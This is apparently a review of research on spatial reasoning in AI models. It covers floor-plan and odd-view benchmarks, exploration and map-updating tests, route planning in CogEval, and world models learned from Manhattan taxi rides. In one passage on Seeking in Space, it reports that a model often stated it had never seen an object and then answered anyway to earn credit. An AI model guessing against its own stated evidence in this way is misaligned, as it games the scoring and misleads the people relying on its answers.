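By autumn 2026, the best models could turn photographs of an apartment into a floor plan about as well as people, at least on one measure. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model receives about 20 photographs of an apartment's interior and must draw a plan showing the rooms, their relative sizes and the doorways between them. As of late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as people. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.544, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.497. GPT-5.5, one of the best models when the benchmark came out in May, scored 0.362.

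The score mostly measures whether the plan connects the right rooms. Half of it is overlap, the number of connections shared by the model's plan and the real apartment divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the hall of an apartment opens onto the kitchen, bedroom and bathroom, and the kitchen opens onto the living room. If the plan's only connections are from the hall to the kitchen, bedroom and living room, two of them are right. Five different connections appear in the plan or the apartment, so the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4.

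Another 20% depends on how many doors each room has. How densely the rooms are connected and the number of rooms count for 10% each, and the number of doors and orientation count for 5% each. Andon Labs then rescales the total so that a random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

The scoring also accepts plans that are rotated or mirrored. A plan with the bedroom on the left of the hall scores the same as one with the bedroom on the right, if the rest of the plan is mirrored too. Most of the score therefore tests for a cognitive graph (which places connect), and very little of it tests for a cognitive map.

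The tie with people is also inexact, because models drew plans for 50 apartments and people for only 12, which may have been harder or easier than average. Models also worked through the apartments in order and kept a notepad, in which the best ones recorded what apartments are usually like. Knowing that bathrooms tend to open off the hall helps a model draw a plan, but it is not information about where things are in a particular apartment. Even so, going from 0.362 to 0.586 in about five months is rapid progress.

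### Finding the view that doesn't fit

*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Princeton, found a very large gap between models and people. Each of its 1,000 questions shows four computer-generated pictures of a room from different positions. Three show the same room, and the fourth shows it after one change. The model has to pick the odd one out without knowing what changed.

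In one example, a basketball is missing from two of the four pictures. The first clearly shows the place where the ball should be, so it is inconsistent with the other pictures. In the second, that place is outside the frame, so the ball's absence is consistent with them. To tell these cases apart, a model has to combine the views to work out where the ball would appear in each picture.

Cao and colleagues tested six models: GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5. They did not test Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each kind of change. Guessing would score 25%.

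| Change to the room | Questions | People | GPT-6 Astra Pro | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swap places | 101 | 97.0 | 92.1 | 58.4 |
| An object's identity or look changes | 101 | 97.0 | 83.2 | 56.4 |
| The room is mirrored | 101 | 95.0 | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| An object disappears | 101 | 98.0 | 61.4 | 42.6 |
| An object moves | 250 | 71.6 | 27.2 | 16.0 |
| An object turns | 346 | 76.0 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
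| All questions | 1,000 | 83.3 | 39.7 | 24.2 |

Astra Pro gave bad reasons for some of its correct answers. Its score fell from 39.7% to 34.9% when the researchers also required an explanation that pointed to real and sufficient evidence in the pictures. They did not ask people for explanations, so the human score of 83.3% is comparable only with the 39.7%.

The models scored so far below 25% on turned objects that they cannot have been guessing. The test's design drew them to the wrong picture. Cao and colleagues studied the mistakes of five models in an early trial and used the findings to design distractors, which are pictures of the unchanged room that look different because of the angle or because something blocks the view. In the pictures from that trial, models chose the distractor far more often than either of the other unchanged views. When the researchers replaced the distractor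 with a clear frontal view, Astra Pro got every question about swapped or missing objects right, and its score on moved objects rose from under 30% to over 60%.

Astra Pro's 39.7% measures performance on pictures chosen to mislead models, so it does not estimate how often the model would notice a change in an ordinary set of photographs. The pictures are still a good test of whether a model combines the views, because a model that did so would find the distractor consistent with the other views. People looked at the same distractors and mostly were not fooled.

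*OneScene-Bench* (2026) reports that models often assume that views are consistent without checking whether they agree. This matters outside a test, where nobody tells a model that one of its pictures is wrong. The paper also reports that more views helped at first, but every model's score peaked before the sixth.

### Knowing where the camera was

Cao and colleagues then tried to help Astra Pro on 100 of the questions, which they had chosen partly by its first answers, 24 right and 76 wrong. Because of that selection, its score would probably have risen on a second attempt even without help, so 24% is a misleading baseline. A better one is the 40% it scored in a new run with advice on how to compare the pictures. When they also gave it the exact position, direction and lens settings of each camera, it scored 61%.

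Nearly half of that improvement came from moved objects, where correct answers rose from 4 to 14 out of 20. Camera positions give the model the second step of joining views. If an object is further left in one picture, either it or the camera may have moved, and the model can use the camera positions to calculate where the object should appear if it has stayed still. The result agrees with SPACE's check on GPT-4o two years earlier, in which the model often could not identify how the camera had moved between two frames.

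Turned objects stayed difficult, with 7 of 18 correct. To notice that an armchair has turned by 30 degrees, a model has to work out the chair's orientation in each picture, which it can't get from the camera's position. Tasnim and colleagues had already found that models were weak at judging which way things face.

In another condition, GPT-6 Astra had software tools and was required to build a rough three-dimensional reconstruction of the room before answering. It got 47% right, including 9 of the 12 questions about missing objects but only 3 of the 20 about moved ones. As with the grid maps, a reconstruction helps only if it is accurate, and the model had to estimate the camera positions itself.

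Training helped a small model more. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 700 of the questions and tested it on 201 from other rooms. Training on answers alone raised its score from 21.9% to 33.3%, and adding explanations of what had changed raised it to 41.8%. On turned objects, the model scored 58.2%, compared with Astra Pro's 7.2% on the full set. But the training and test questions came from the same process, so the model may have learned to recognise the distractors. Brown and colleagues raised the same concern about VSI-Bench. When the researchers showed the four pictures in different orders, the trained model got only 11.9% of the questions right in every order, though the order would not matter to a model with a stable layout of the room.

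### Level with people on one test, far behind on the other

Gemini 4 Carbon matched people at drawing floor plans, while the best model in *Same Space or Not* scored less than half as much as people did at finding the odd picture out. The gap is partly due to comparing different models, and Gemini 4 might do better on the second task. But the difference in models can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-6 Astra reached 85% of the human score on floor plans, while a version of it reached 48% on the odd picture out.

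The two human scores also mean different things. People scored only 0.586 out of 1 on floor plans, so a model could match them while making many mistakes. Floor plans earn partial credit, and a model that fails to match two of the 20 photographs to each other may find the same doorway in a third. *Same Space or Not* has four pictures and one right answer, and one of the other pictures is often there to mislead.

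The most important difference between the two tests is the knowledge they require. None of the six changes in *Same Space or Not* would necessarily alter which rooms connect. Moving a table or turning a chair doesn't change a floor plan, and *Blueprint-Bench 2* accepts mirrored plans. A model with a good cognitive graph and poor geometry could therefore match people on floor plans and still miss most of the changes.

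Astra Pro's scores on different kinds of change fit this explanation. When two objects swap places, a record of which objects are next to each other is enough to detect the change, and Astra Pro came within 5 points of people. When an object moves or turns but keeps the same neighbours, the model needs distances and angles, and it trailed people by 44 points on moves and 69 on turns. The distractors affected some kinds of change more than others, so they account for part of this difference. But when Cao and colleagues replaced them with a clear frontal view, Astra Pro found every swap and still missed many of the moved objects.

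## Exploring a place and updating the map

In most of the tests so far, researchers chose the views. A model that explores for itself has to decide where to go, which way to look and when it has seen enough. To choose a useful next view, it has to track which parts of the place are still uncertain. A model that wrongly treats a room as fully seen will leave and miss the view that would correct the mistake. *ESI-Bench* (2026), a test in simulated homes, attributes most failures to this kind of chain, in which poor movements lead to poor views and then to further errors.

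The value of a view can be measured by how far it narrows down where things are. Suppose a lamp could be on any of the 400 squares of a 20 by 20 map. With $C$ squares still possible, the information gained so far is

$$1 - \frac{\log C}{\log 400}$$

This score is 0 at the start and 1 when only one possible square is left. A view that leaves 20 possible squares brings it to 0.5, and repeating the same view adds nothing. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) averaged the score over all the objects in a scene to measure how efficiently models explored.

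### Theory of Space

The test generates homes with three connected rooms, each 6 by 6 squares with four objects in it. The model starts at a random spot and is told the number of rooms and the names of the objects. It can go to an object it sees, turn by a multiple of 90 degrees, or look at the 90-degree view in front of it. It has 20 steps to learn the layout but can stop earlier. It then answers nine kinds of open-ended questions, such as which direction one object is from another or what it would see from a given position.

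Each home has a text version, in which the model receives phrases such as "chair is front-left and near" when it looks, and an image version, in which it receives a computer-generated picture.

To separate exploring from reasoning, Zhang and colleagues also wrote programs that explore by fixed rules. The program for images turns full circle, enters the next room and does the same. In the "given views" condition, a model receives the program's record and only has to answer the questions. The table shows the average scores in percent.

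| | Images, given views | Images, own exploration | Text, given views | Text, own exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 46.0 | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5 | 57.3 | 86.5 | 81.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.1 | 29.6 | 73.6 | 65.9 |
| People | – | 96.4 | – | 86.7 |

Only three people took part, in five homes per version, but their 39-point lead over the best model on images is too large to attribute to the small sample. People did better with images than with text, while every model in the table did worse with images.

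The models also explored inefficiently. They took about 14 to 20 steps on average when working from images, compared with about 9 for the program and 9.8 for people. GPT-5.2 tended to head for each new door as soon as it saw it, leaving rooms half explored. Gemini 3 Pro usually looked around a room before moving on, much as the program did, and lost only 3 points by exploring for itself. GPT-5.2's loss grew with the size of the home, from 8 points with two rooms to 12 with four.

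Zhang and colleagues call active exploration the bottleneck, but in their own results reading the images costs more. When GPT-5.2 received the record of the same nine-step program in both versions, it scored 83.9% from text and 57.1% from images, a difference of 27 points. Having to explore for itself cost it another 11. (The 90.4% in the table comes from a more thorough program, which the researchers used only for text.)

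### A map at every step

After each step, the researchers had the model write out a map in a fixed format, with its starting point at (0, 0). It listed the position of every object seen so far and the direction each one faced. A second, local map covered only what was in view. They then calculated four main scores:

- Correctness is how well the final map matches the real layout.
- Perception is how accurately the local map records objects when they first come into view.
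- Stability is how often the entry for an object seen earlier is no worse than it was one step before.
- Self-tracking is how accurately the map implies the model's own position and heading.

| Score (%) | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, position | 42.0 | 62.5 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Correctness, orientation | 20.2 | 32.2 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
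| Perception, position | 72.4 | 68.5 | 86.8 | 88.2 |
| Perception, orientation | 33.5 | 43.8 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Stability, position | 56.4 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| Stability, orientation | 65.4 | 61.8 | 96.7 | 90.8 |
| Self-tracking, position | 64.7 | 73.9 | 86.7 | 85.2 |
| Self-tracking, heading | 93.3 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 99.9 |

The models identified the orientation of objects from images correctly 20% to 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. They were nearly always right about their own heading, which they could calculate by adding up the turns they had chosen.

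GPT-5.2's position score fell from 72.4% when objects first came into view to 42.0% on the final map. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models overwrite correct entries with wrong ones. This probably explains part of the drop, but objects missing from the map also lower the final score. A model that recorded only 9 of the 12 objects could score at most 75%, even if all 9 positions were correct.

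The stability scores could also mean that models estimate positions afresh at each step instead of keeping a map. If a model did this with errors of about the same size each time, its entries would get worse about half the time, and its stability score would be around 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 56.4% from images, which is not far above that.

### Moving objects in secret

In the revision test, the researchers moved or turned four objects after the model had finished exploring. The model kept its record of the first visit and had to explore again to find the changes. The test is adapted from psychologists' false-belief tests, in which something moves while a person is not looking.

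Suppose a lamp stands at (2, 4), and the model's map records it there. The researchers move the lamp to (6, 4). The model returns to (4, 0), faces north and sees the lamp 4 units ahead and 2 units to the right. The old entry puts the lamp 2 units to the left, so the model should change the entry to (6, 4). If the entry stays at (2, 4) or moves only part of the way, say to (3, 4), Zhang and colleagues call this belief inertia.

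To score this, they compare two arrows that both start from the lamp's new position. One leads to the old entry and is (−4, 0), and the other leads to the updated entry and is (−3, 0). If $\varphi$ is the angle between the arrows, $m$ is how far the entry moved and $\sigma$ is the model's typical error on objects that stayed put, the inertia is

$$\cos\varphi \times e^{-m^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here the arrows point the same way, so the cosine is 1. With $m = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the inertia is about 0.61. An entry left at (2, 4) would score 1, and one moved to (5, 4) would score about 0.01. Errors in random directions average to roughly 0. For objects that turned, inertia is the share whose orientation on the map stayed the same.

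From text, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 98% or more at identifying the changed objects and had little inertia. From images, GPT-5.2 scored 68.0% at identifying moved objects but only 14.3% for turned objects, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.5% and 23.9%. Inertia on orientation was 5.5% from text and 68.9% from images for GPT-5.2, and 7.9% and 51.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Inertia on position from images was 34.7% for GPT-5.2 and 14.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 also took about six more steps after seeing the last changed object, so it often did not detect that it had seen everything it needed.

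Much of the 68.9% inertia is probably a problem with reading the images, since both models updated nearly every orientation when the text stated it. Stanford AI Lab's summary of the study presents the figure as a failure to overwrite memory despite direct observation, but a model that cannot tell which way a chair faces gets no usable evidence that the chair has turned. A model that wrote "north" for every chair would have an inertia of 100% without remembering anything. Liao (2026) warns in *SpaMEM* that studies often confuse errors of perception with failures of memory. Researchers could separate the two by showing the model the new picture without the earlier record. If the model gave the right orientation without the record but kept the old one with it, the old belief would be the cause.

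GPT-5.2 could read positions from images fairly well, so its inertia on position is better evidence that the old map was influencing its answers. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) reports a similar effect in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The researchers took 100 cases in which an agent had ignored a new observation in its reasoning, probed the agent's beliefs before and after that observation, and found that the beliefs had not updated. Because the researchers selected only failures, the result does not show how often beliefs fail to update.

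Models can also fail to update a scene when someone tells them about a change. In one example from *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), a table moves with a computer mouse on it, but models leave the mouse in its old position. In others, models treat everything behind a removed object as visible, although a second object still blocks the view.

### Newer models in real rooms

*Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested exploration on much newer models than those in *Theory of Space*, which date from late 2025. It used photographs from 72 scanned indoor scenes. A model starts at one photograph, moves through the others for up to 40 steps, and answers several questions about distances and directions. The software reports the model's position and heading after every move, but shows only the starting photograph and the last eight. Nothing in the rooms changes, so the test measures exploration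 and memory but not how models revise their maps.

Liu and colleagues compared each model's own exploration with a random walk and with the shortest route past everything it needed to see. The model normally received all the photographs at once for the random walk and the shortest route, but only the start and the last eight photographs during its own exploration. They therefore also scored the random walk with only the start and the last eight.

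| Model | Own exploration | Random walk, all views | Random walk, recent views | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 70.1 | 61.7 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.7 | 61.8 | 43.2 | 89.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 46.8 | 80.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 55.1 | 61.4 | 37.8 | 86.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 45.2 | 55.6 | 43.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.3 | 54.0 | 46.5 | 67.5 |

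The newer models still score lower when they explore than when they are given good views, by 12 points for Opus and 21 for Sol. But the four highest-scoring models beat a random walk with the same memory by 12 to 26 points, so they were choosing useful views. Much of the loss came from forgetting what they had seen. *Thinking on Maps* (2025), which studied agents exploring symbolic maps, also found that how an agent stored its experience mattered a great deal.

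Opus leads partly because it guesses. Declining to answer received no credit unless the question was unanswerable, and in 37.4% of its explorations Opus wrote that it had never seen an object, then answered anyway. Terra answered only 61% of the answerable questions but scored 87.1% on those, while Opus answered every answerable question and scored 79.2%.

The human comparison is less useful here than in Theory of Space because the human participants did not explore. They were given the necessary photographs for 196 questions and scored 82.5%, while Sol scored 83.1% on the same questions. With good views, the best models do about as well as people in these rooms, but it is unknown how they compare at finding those views.

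ESI-Bench found that models did much better when they explored than when they received views passively, the opposite of what Theory of Space found. Both results can hold if the quality of the given views differed between the two papers. Opus's own exploration worked better than a random walk but worse than the shortest route, so whether exploring "helps" depends on which of these it is compared with.

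Controlling the camera can help models. *SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, on building and mechanical puzzles in which they chose their own camera angles. On tasks where objects hid one another, locking the camera lowered the average score from 58.3 to 37.8. But in 22% of the 227 failed attempts, the models got stuck looking repeatedly without making progress.

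### Whether the written map is the model's belief

The scores for maps, stability and inertia are based on maps the model wrote when asked. Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways whether these maps reflect what the model uses to answer questions.

Zhang and colleagues first gave the models a correct map, and scores rose to about 95%. The map format therefore holds enough information to answer the questions, though this does not show that a model normally relies on such a map. When the models wrote their own map before answering, their scores fell slightly. On VSI-Bench, by contrast, drawing a grid first had improved answers about distance. The researchers conclude that the model's internal belief is richer than the map it writes.

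Models with better maps of a scene also answered more questions about it correctly. With text input, the correlation between map quality and score was 0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.47 for Gemini 3 Pro. With images, it was 0.57 and 0.65. Map quality therefore accounts for about 17% to 42% of the variation in scores (the correlations squared). Some of this correlation would appear even if the answers never depended on the map, since a model that missed half a room would do badly on both the map and the questions.

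A model may also have no lasting belief about the layout for its map to reveal. If it can still access all its observations, it can work out each answer from them separately, and can work out a map the same way when asked. Liu and colleagues' results on memory support this for one model. At the end of its exploration, GPT-6.1 Terra gave a position for 91.4% of the objects in photographs it could still see, with a typical error of 0.42 metres. For objects it had seen only in photographs no longer available, it gave a position for 14.6%, with a typical error of 1.42 metres. It still had a written record of all its movements, but evidently had not kept track of where the objects were.

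Claude Opus 5.5's score fell only from 87% to 83% when the evidence for a question was no longer in view, so it must have retained some information. It may have used the short notes that the test allowed. Liu and colleagues asked only Terra and Haiku for maps, so it is unclear whether Opus kept a layout or a list of separate facts.

In a study of text-only reasoning, *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) found that models mostly stored relationships as links between pairs and combined them when a question required it, instead of placing everything in one coordinate system beforehand. This is another reason to think that models assemble maps on request. Despite the paper's title, what they found is closer to a cognitive graph than to a cognitive map in the sense used here. This finding also fits An and colleagues' description of spatial information inside small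 models as fragile and short-lived.

To test whether a model's map and its answers come from the same beliefs, comparing individual mistakes would be better than comparing average scores. If they do, a model whose map wrongly puts the lamp west of the sofa should also say "west" when asked where the lamp is relative to the sofa. If its answers are often right where its map is wrong, or wrong in a different way, it probably produced the map only because it was asked to.

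## Planning routes over a network of places

Planning a route doesn't always require distances and angles. A passenger on an underground railway only needs to know which stations connect, and a cognitive graph is enough for that. Researchers draw such a network with a node for each place and a link for each direct connection. A route is a chain of links, and the shortest route between two places has the fewest links, or the smallest total length if the links have lengths.

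Since a traveller may have memorised a correct route, it is more informative to change something and see whether her plan changes correctly.

### Changing the rewards or the links

CogEval, the 2023 study by Momennejad and colleagues, tested language models in this way. In its simplest example, a visitor in a lobby can enter room 1 or room 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where a chest holds 50 dollars. After the visitor has taken both routes, the question is which room to choose from the lobby, and the answer is room 2. The researchers then made one of several changes:

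| Change | What is different | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Room 2 |
| Reward | The chest in room 5 now holds 100 dollars | Room 1 |
| Links | Room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 to room 5 | Room 1 |
| Shortcut | A new room 7 leads straight from the lobby to room 6 | Room 7 |
| Detour | The usual door to room 6 no longer opens, but rooms 7 and 8 lead there | Room 7 |

Psychologists call the change of rewards "reward revaluation" and the change of links "transition revaluation". When the links change, the visitor learns this by being placed in room 3 and then in room 4, but she never walks the new route from the lobby. If she remembers only that room 2 led to 50 dollars, she will choose it again and get 10. To choose correctly, she has to combine three facts: room 1 leads to room 3, room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 6 holds 50 dollars.

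In this example, a model could get the two revaluation questions right by switching its answer whenever a question mentions a change. Room 2 is the wrong answer after every change in the table, and those two questions have only one other room as an option. Adding some changes that don't affect the best choice would rule out this strategy.

### CogEval's results

Momennejad and colleagues reported results for eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's first Claude and Meta's LLaMA-13B. They used six networks from earlier experiments with people: two sets of parallel lines (7 and 13 places), a branching tree (7 places), and three networks made of densely connected clusters (15, 16 and 21 places). The places were numbered rooms, unnumbered rooms or, in a social version, people linked by acquaintance. They asked the OpenAI models each question 30 times at each of three levels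 of randomness, and the other models once at each level.

The original experiments used pictures or videos, so the models could not have seen the written questions in training. For the same reason, there are no human scores for the written versions. The table gives average scores for four of the models, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal one link away | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
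| Goal two links away | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Goal three links away | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Route to the best reward | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Same, after a reward change | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Same, after a link change | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Shortcut | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Detour | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

GPT-4's scores fell quickly as routes got longer. If it had got each link right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would have completed three-link routes 97% of the time (0.99³). It completed only 55% of them, so its difficulty was in combining links.

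The scores are weaker evidence about adapting to changes, because GPT-4 did no worse after a change to the rewards or links than on the original problem. It had trouble finding the best route even before any change, much as the models in SPACE had trouble repeating a route. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 on a separate set of reward changes that required a new policy (a rule for what to do in each place), but the other models' scores were also near their lowest on these changes.

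The number of places did not determine how hard a network was. The models as a group did worse on the 7-place tree than on the 13-place lines, and worse on the 15-place network of three clusters than on the 16-place network of four, which has more paths between its clusters. Using a statistical analysis of all the answers, Momennejad and colleagues estimated the odds of a correct answer on each network as a multiple of the odds on the 7-place lines. The estimates were 0.54 for the 16-place clusters, 0.32 for the 13-place lines, 0.23 for the 15-place clusters, 0.17 for the 21-place clusters and 0.07 for the tree. These are not average differences, because the analysis also adjusted for particular combinations of network, task and type of place.

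Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the models did better on simple networks because the questions gave whole routes. In the six-room example, the text contains the sequence lobby, 1, 3, 5, and a model has to change at most one step. For the clustered networks, the text lists only single links, and the model has to build the route from them. Success on the simple networks may therefore show only that the models can reproduce routes from the prompt.

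### Invented links, loops and long routes

On the clustered networks, the models failed in three ways. Some routes used links that did not exist, which happened in more than 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans. Some went round in loops. Others reached the goal but were longer than necessary, sometimes taking several steps to reach an adjacent place.

The models could usually list the pairs of connected places correctly when asked, so they had not simply misread the description. But when GPT-4 had to find the shortest route to a place one cluster away, it failed all 30 times at the lowest randomness setting and succeeded at most 10% of the time at higher settings. Momennejad and colleagues conclude that the models did not understand the network's structure. A simpler possibility is that the models could identify the links but had no reliable procedure for searching them, which would produce the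 same mistakes.

A further experiment shows that clustered networks vary in difficulty. GPT-4 received networks of three blocks, with five places in each, and had to work out which places belonged together. It did worse when each block was a simple line and better as the number of links within blocks increased. However, dense blocks are easier to tell apart, so the task may have become easier. The experiment also tested finding groups, which is a different problem from finding routes through them.

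### Prompting a model to search

If the models lacked a search procedure, telling them to use one should help. Momennejad and colleagues tested this by adding a general description of breadth-first search to some of the questions they gave GPT-4. It checks every place one link from the start, then every place two links away, and so on, which means the first route it finds to the goal is a shortest one. Other prompts described depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next and may find a longer route.

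Both descriptions helped GPT-4 find shortest routes within a cluster. For places one cluster away, only the description of breadth-first search helped, and only slightly, at the middle level of randomness. A model given a short description of a method may not carry it out, and keeping a correct list of places to visit becomes harder as the search spreads.

Prompts to reason step by step had equally uneven effects on questions about shortcuts. On questions without teleportation, they raised GPT-4's score from 0.56 to 1.00 and GPT-3.5's from 0.52 to 1.00, but lowered the score of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, from 0.49 to 0.09. When the shortcut was a portal that could lead to any room, GPT-4 scored 0.54 without the prompt and 0.50 with it.

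Another approach is to build the search into the software around the model. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes MAP, a system that searches through a tree of possible actions and divides planning among several modules, each a language model with a role inspired by the brain's prefrontal cortex. Good plans from such a system would be evidence that the whole system plans well, but the language model might still plan badly on its own.

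CogEval's scores are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Reasoning models now write long working without being asked, and GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes on SnorkelSpatial's long sequences of moves. Such a model would probably solve the six-room problem, though SnorkelSpatial does not ask for routes. Even fairly small models can now combine two links. Qin and colleagues gave 11 open models two stated relationships among three people or things and asked about a relationship that followed from them. The larger models mostly answered correctly, even when random strings of letters replaced the names. But the tasks covered subjects such as family trees and ages, and a route through a clustered network needs far more than two links.

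### Learning Manhattan from taxi rides

CogEval tests whether a model can use a network it has just read about. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead tested what a model learns about one network from millions of trips. They trained small models from scratch on taxi rides in Manhattan, converted into text such as "north, north-east, east". The text for each ride began with codes for the starting point and destination. The models never saw a street map or any ordinary language, so the results do not show what ChatGPT or Claude has learned about New York.

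The true network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers took starting points and destinations from real taxi records but generated the routes themselves in three ways, training a separate model on each. The first model trained on shortest paths, and the second on shortest paths after street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic. The third trained on random walks, which wander through the streets until they reach the destination. The first model had 89 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and the other two had 1.5 billion, so all three were far smaller than today's leading systems.

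All three models did very well on the usual measures. The next turn they rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time. For pairs of places not in the training data, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-paths model were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues argue that legal turns are a poor test of whether a model has learned the map. They illustrate this with a version of the game Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. Players may choose any column that isn't full, so a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time without using any information about the board. Similarly, a turn can be legal at many corners in a city.

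### Compression and distinction

The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. Suppose a taxi can reach the same corner by going east and then north, or north and then east. The same moves are legal from that corner whichever route the taxi took. If a model accepts "north, west" after one route but rejects it after the other, it has made a compression error, because it has treated one place as two.

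Now suppose that one taxi has gone east and another north, so they are at different corners. Both can go north or east next, but if both go north, only the first can then turn east. It therefore takes two turns, "north, east", to tell the corners apart. A model that accepts this continuation for both taxis has made a distinction error.

Distinction has two scores, recall and precision. Recall is the share of continuations that actually separate two places that the model also treats as separating them. Precision is the share of continuations the model treats as separating two places that actually do. For compression, the researchers sampled 30 continuations that the model would produce after one route and checked whether it gave each turn a probability above 1% after the other route. The pair failed if any turn did not meet that threshold.

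The table also gives results for runs in which the researchers replaced some of a model's chosen turns with random legal turns that kept the destination reachable. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction, precision | 35 | 37 | 99 |
| Distinction, recall | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid rides, no detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
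| Valid rides, detours on 1% of turns | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| Valid rides, detours on 10% of turns | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Valid rides, detours on 50% of turns | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Valid rides, detours on 75% of turns | 0 | 0 | 74 |

The shortest-paths model could hardly handle detours. Its training rides averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of rides would include one. The share of valid rides fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that nearly every diverted ride failed. The training data contained no rides that left the shortest path, so one would expect the model to learn how good routes continue but not how to recover after leaving one.

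The random-walks model did far better and distinguished different places almost perfectly. Its compression score was only 50%, but the test is very strict. Half of the pairs would fail if each of the 30 continuations independently had a 2.3% chance of failing. The same model scored 100% when the researchers compared only the next turn.

The type of training data mattered in the board game Othello too. A model trained on championship games scored 0% on compression, while one trained on random legal games scored 98%. Random play reaches positions that experts avoid, so a model can't predict the legal moves by memorising how experts play.

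Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but its compression score was 21% because it often judged the same further clue differently after two equivalent sets of clues. The strictness of the test explains less of the low score here, because each puzzle has only five further clues. If inconsistencies were independent, a score of 21% would correspond to about a 27% chance of inconsistency on each clue.

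### The map with impossible streets

To picture what the model trained on random walks had learned, the researchers had it generate 6,400 rides and drew a map on which those rides would be possible. They started with the real intersections and drew each real street that a ride followed. When the model made an illegal turn, they added a street, chosen to make as many of the next turns legal as possible. Some streets on the resulting map were labelled north-west but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers to pass over other streets.

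Vafa and colleagues drew this map from the model's routes, including its mistakes, and not from its internal activations. Routes from a driver who had a perfect map but sometimes lost track of where she was would also produce impossible streets. They anticipated part of this objection and changed single turns at random in valid rides, at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from these rides was much closer to the true one, so the model was not merely making occasional slips in writing down turns. But random changes to single turns don't imitate a driver who thinks she is at another corner and chooses turns that suit that corner.

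### Losing one's place on a good map

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, tested this explanation by examining the activations of the random-walks model. They found that it represented almost every intersection, and they could usually tell from its activations which intersection a turn would lead to. It also had what they call a goal compass, a representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they removed the compass, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

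They also tested whether the model used its record of where it was. They picked two intersections, each one move from the destination but in different directions, and edited the activations to change the taxi's represented position from one to the other. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the correct move for the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of trials when the researchers inserted the representation of a random intersection.

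The mistakes mostly came from the model confusing its current intersection with another. It represents more than 4,500 intersections within a vector of 1,600 numbers, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, the signal for another can exceed it, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. Many of these mix-ups are harmless, because the model gives similar representations to intersections with the same legal turns.

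The rides that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map made this more likely. They typically started 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training. The signal was weakest when a taxi had made many moves and was still far from its goal, which hardly ever happened in training. Repeated detours also put a taxi in this situation.

Beckmann and colleagues' results also change how to interpret the compression score. They examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the compression test. In every pair, the model's activations represented the taxi at the correct shared intersection after both routes. The failures therefore came later, during a long and unusual continuation. When the researchers kept the same routes but lengthened the continuations by moving the destination further away, the score fell from 98% to 17%.

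Losing track of its position explains some but not all of the model's failures. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of rides without illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which removed about two thirds of the failures. On the hardest detour test, success rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, which removed about a quarter of the failures. However, strengthening the signal at one point in the neural network is a crude fix, and a better one might help more.

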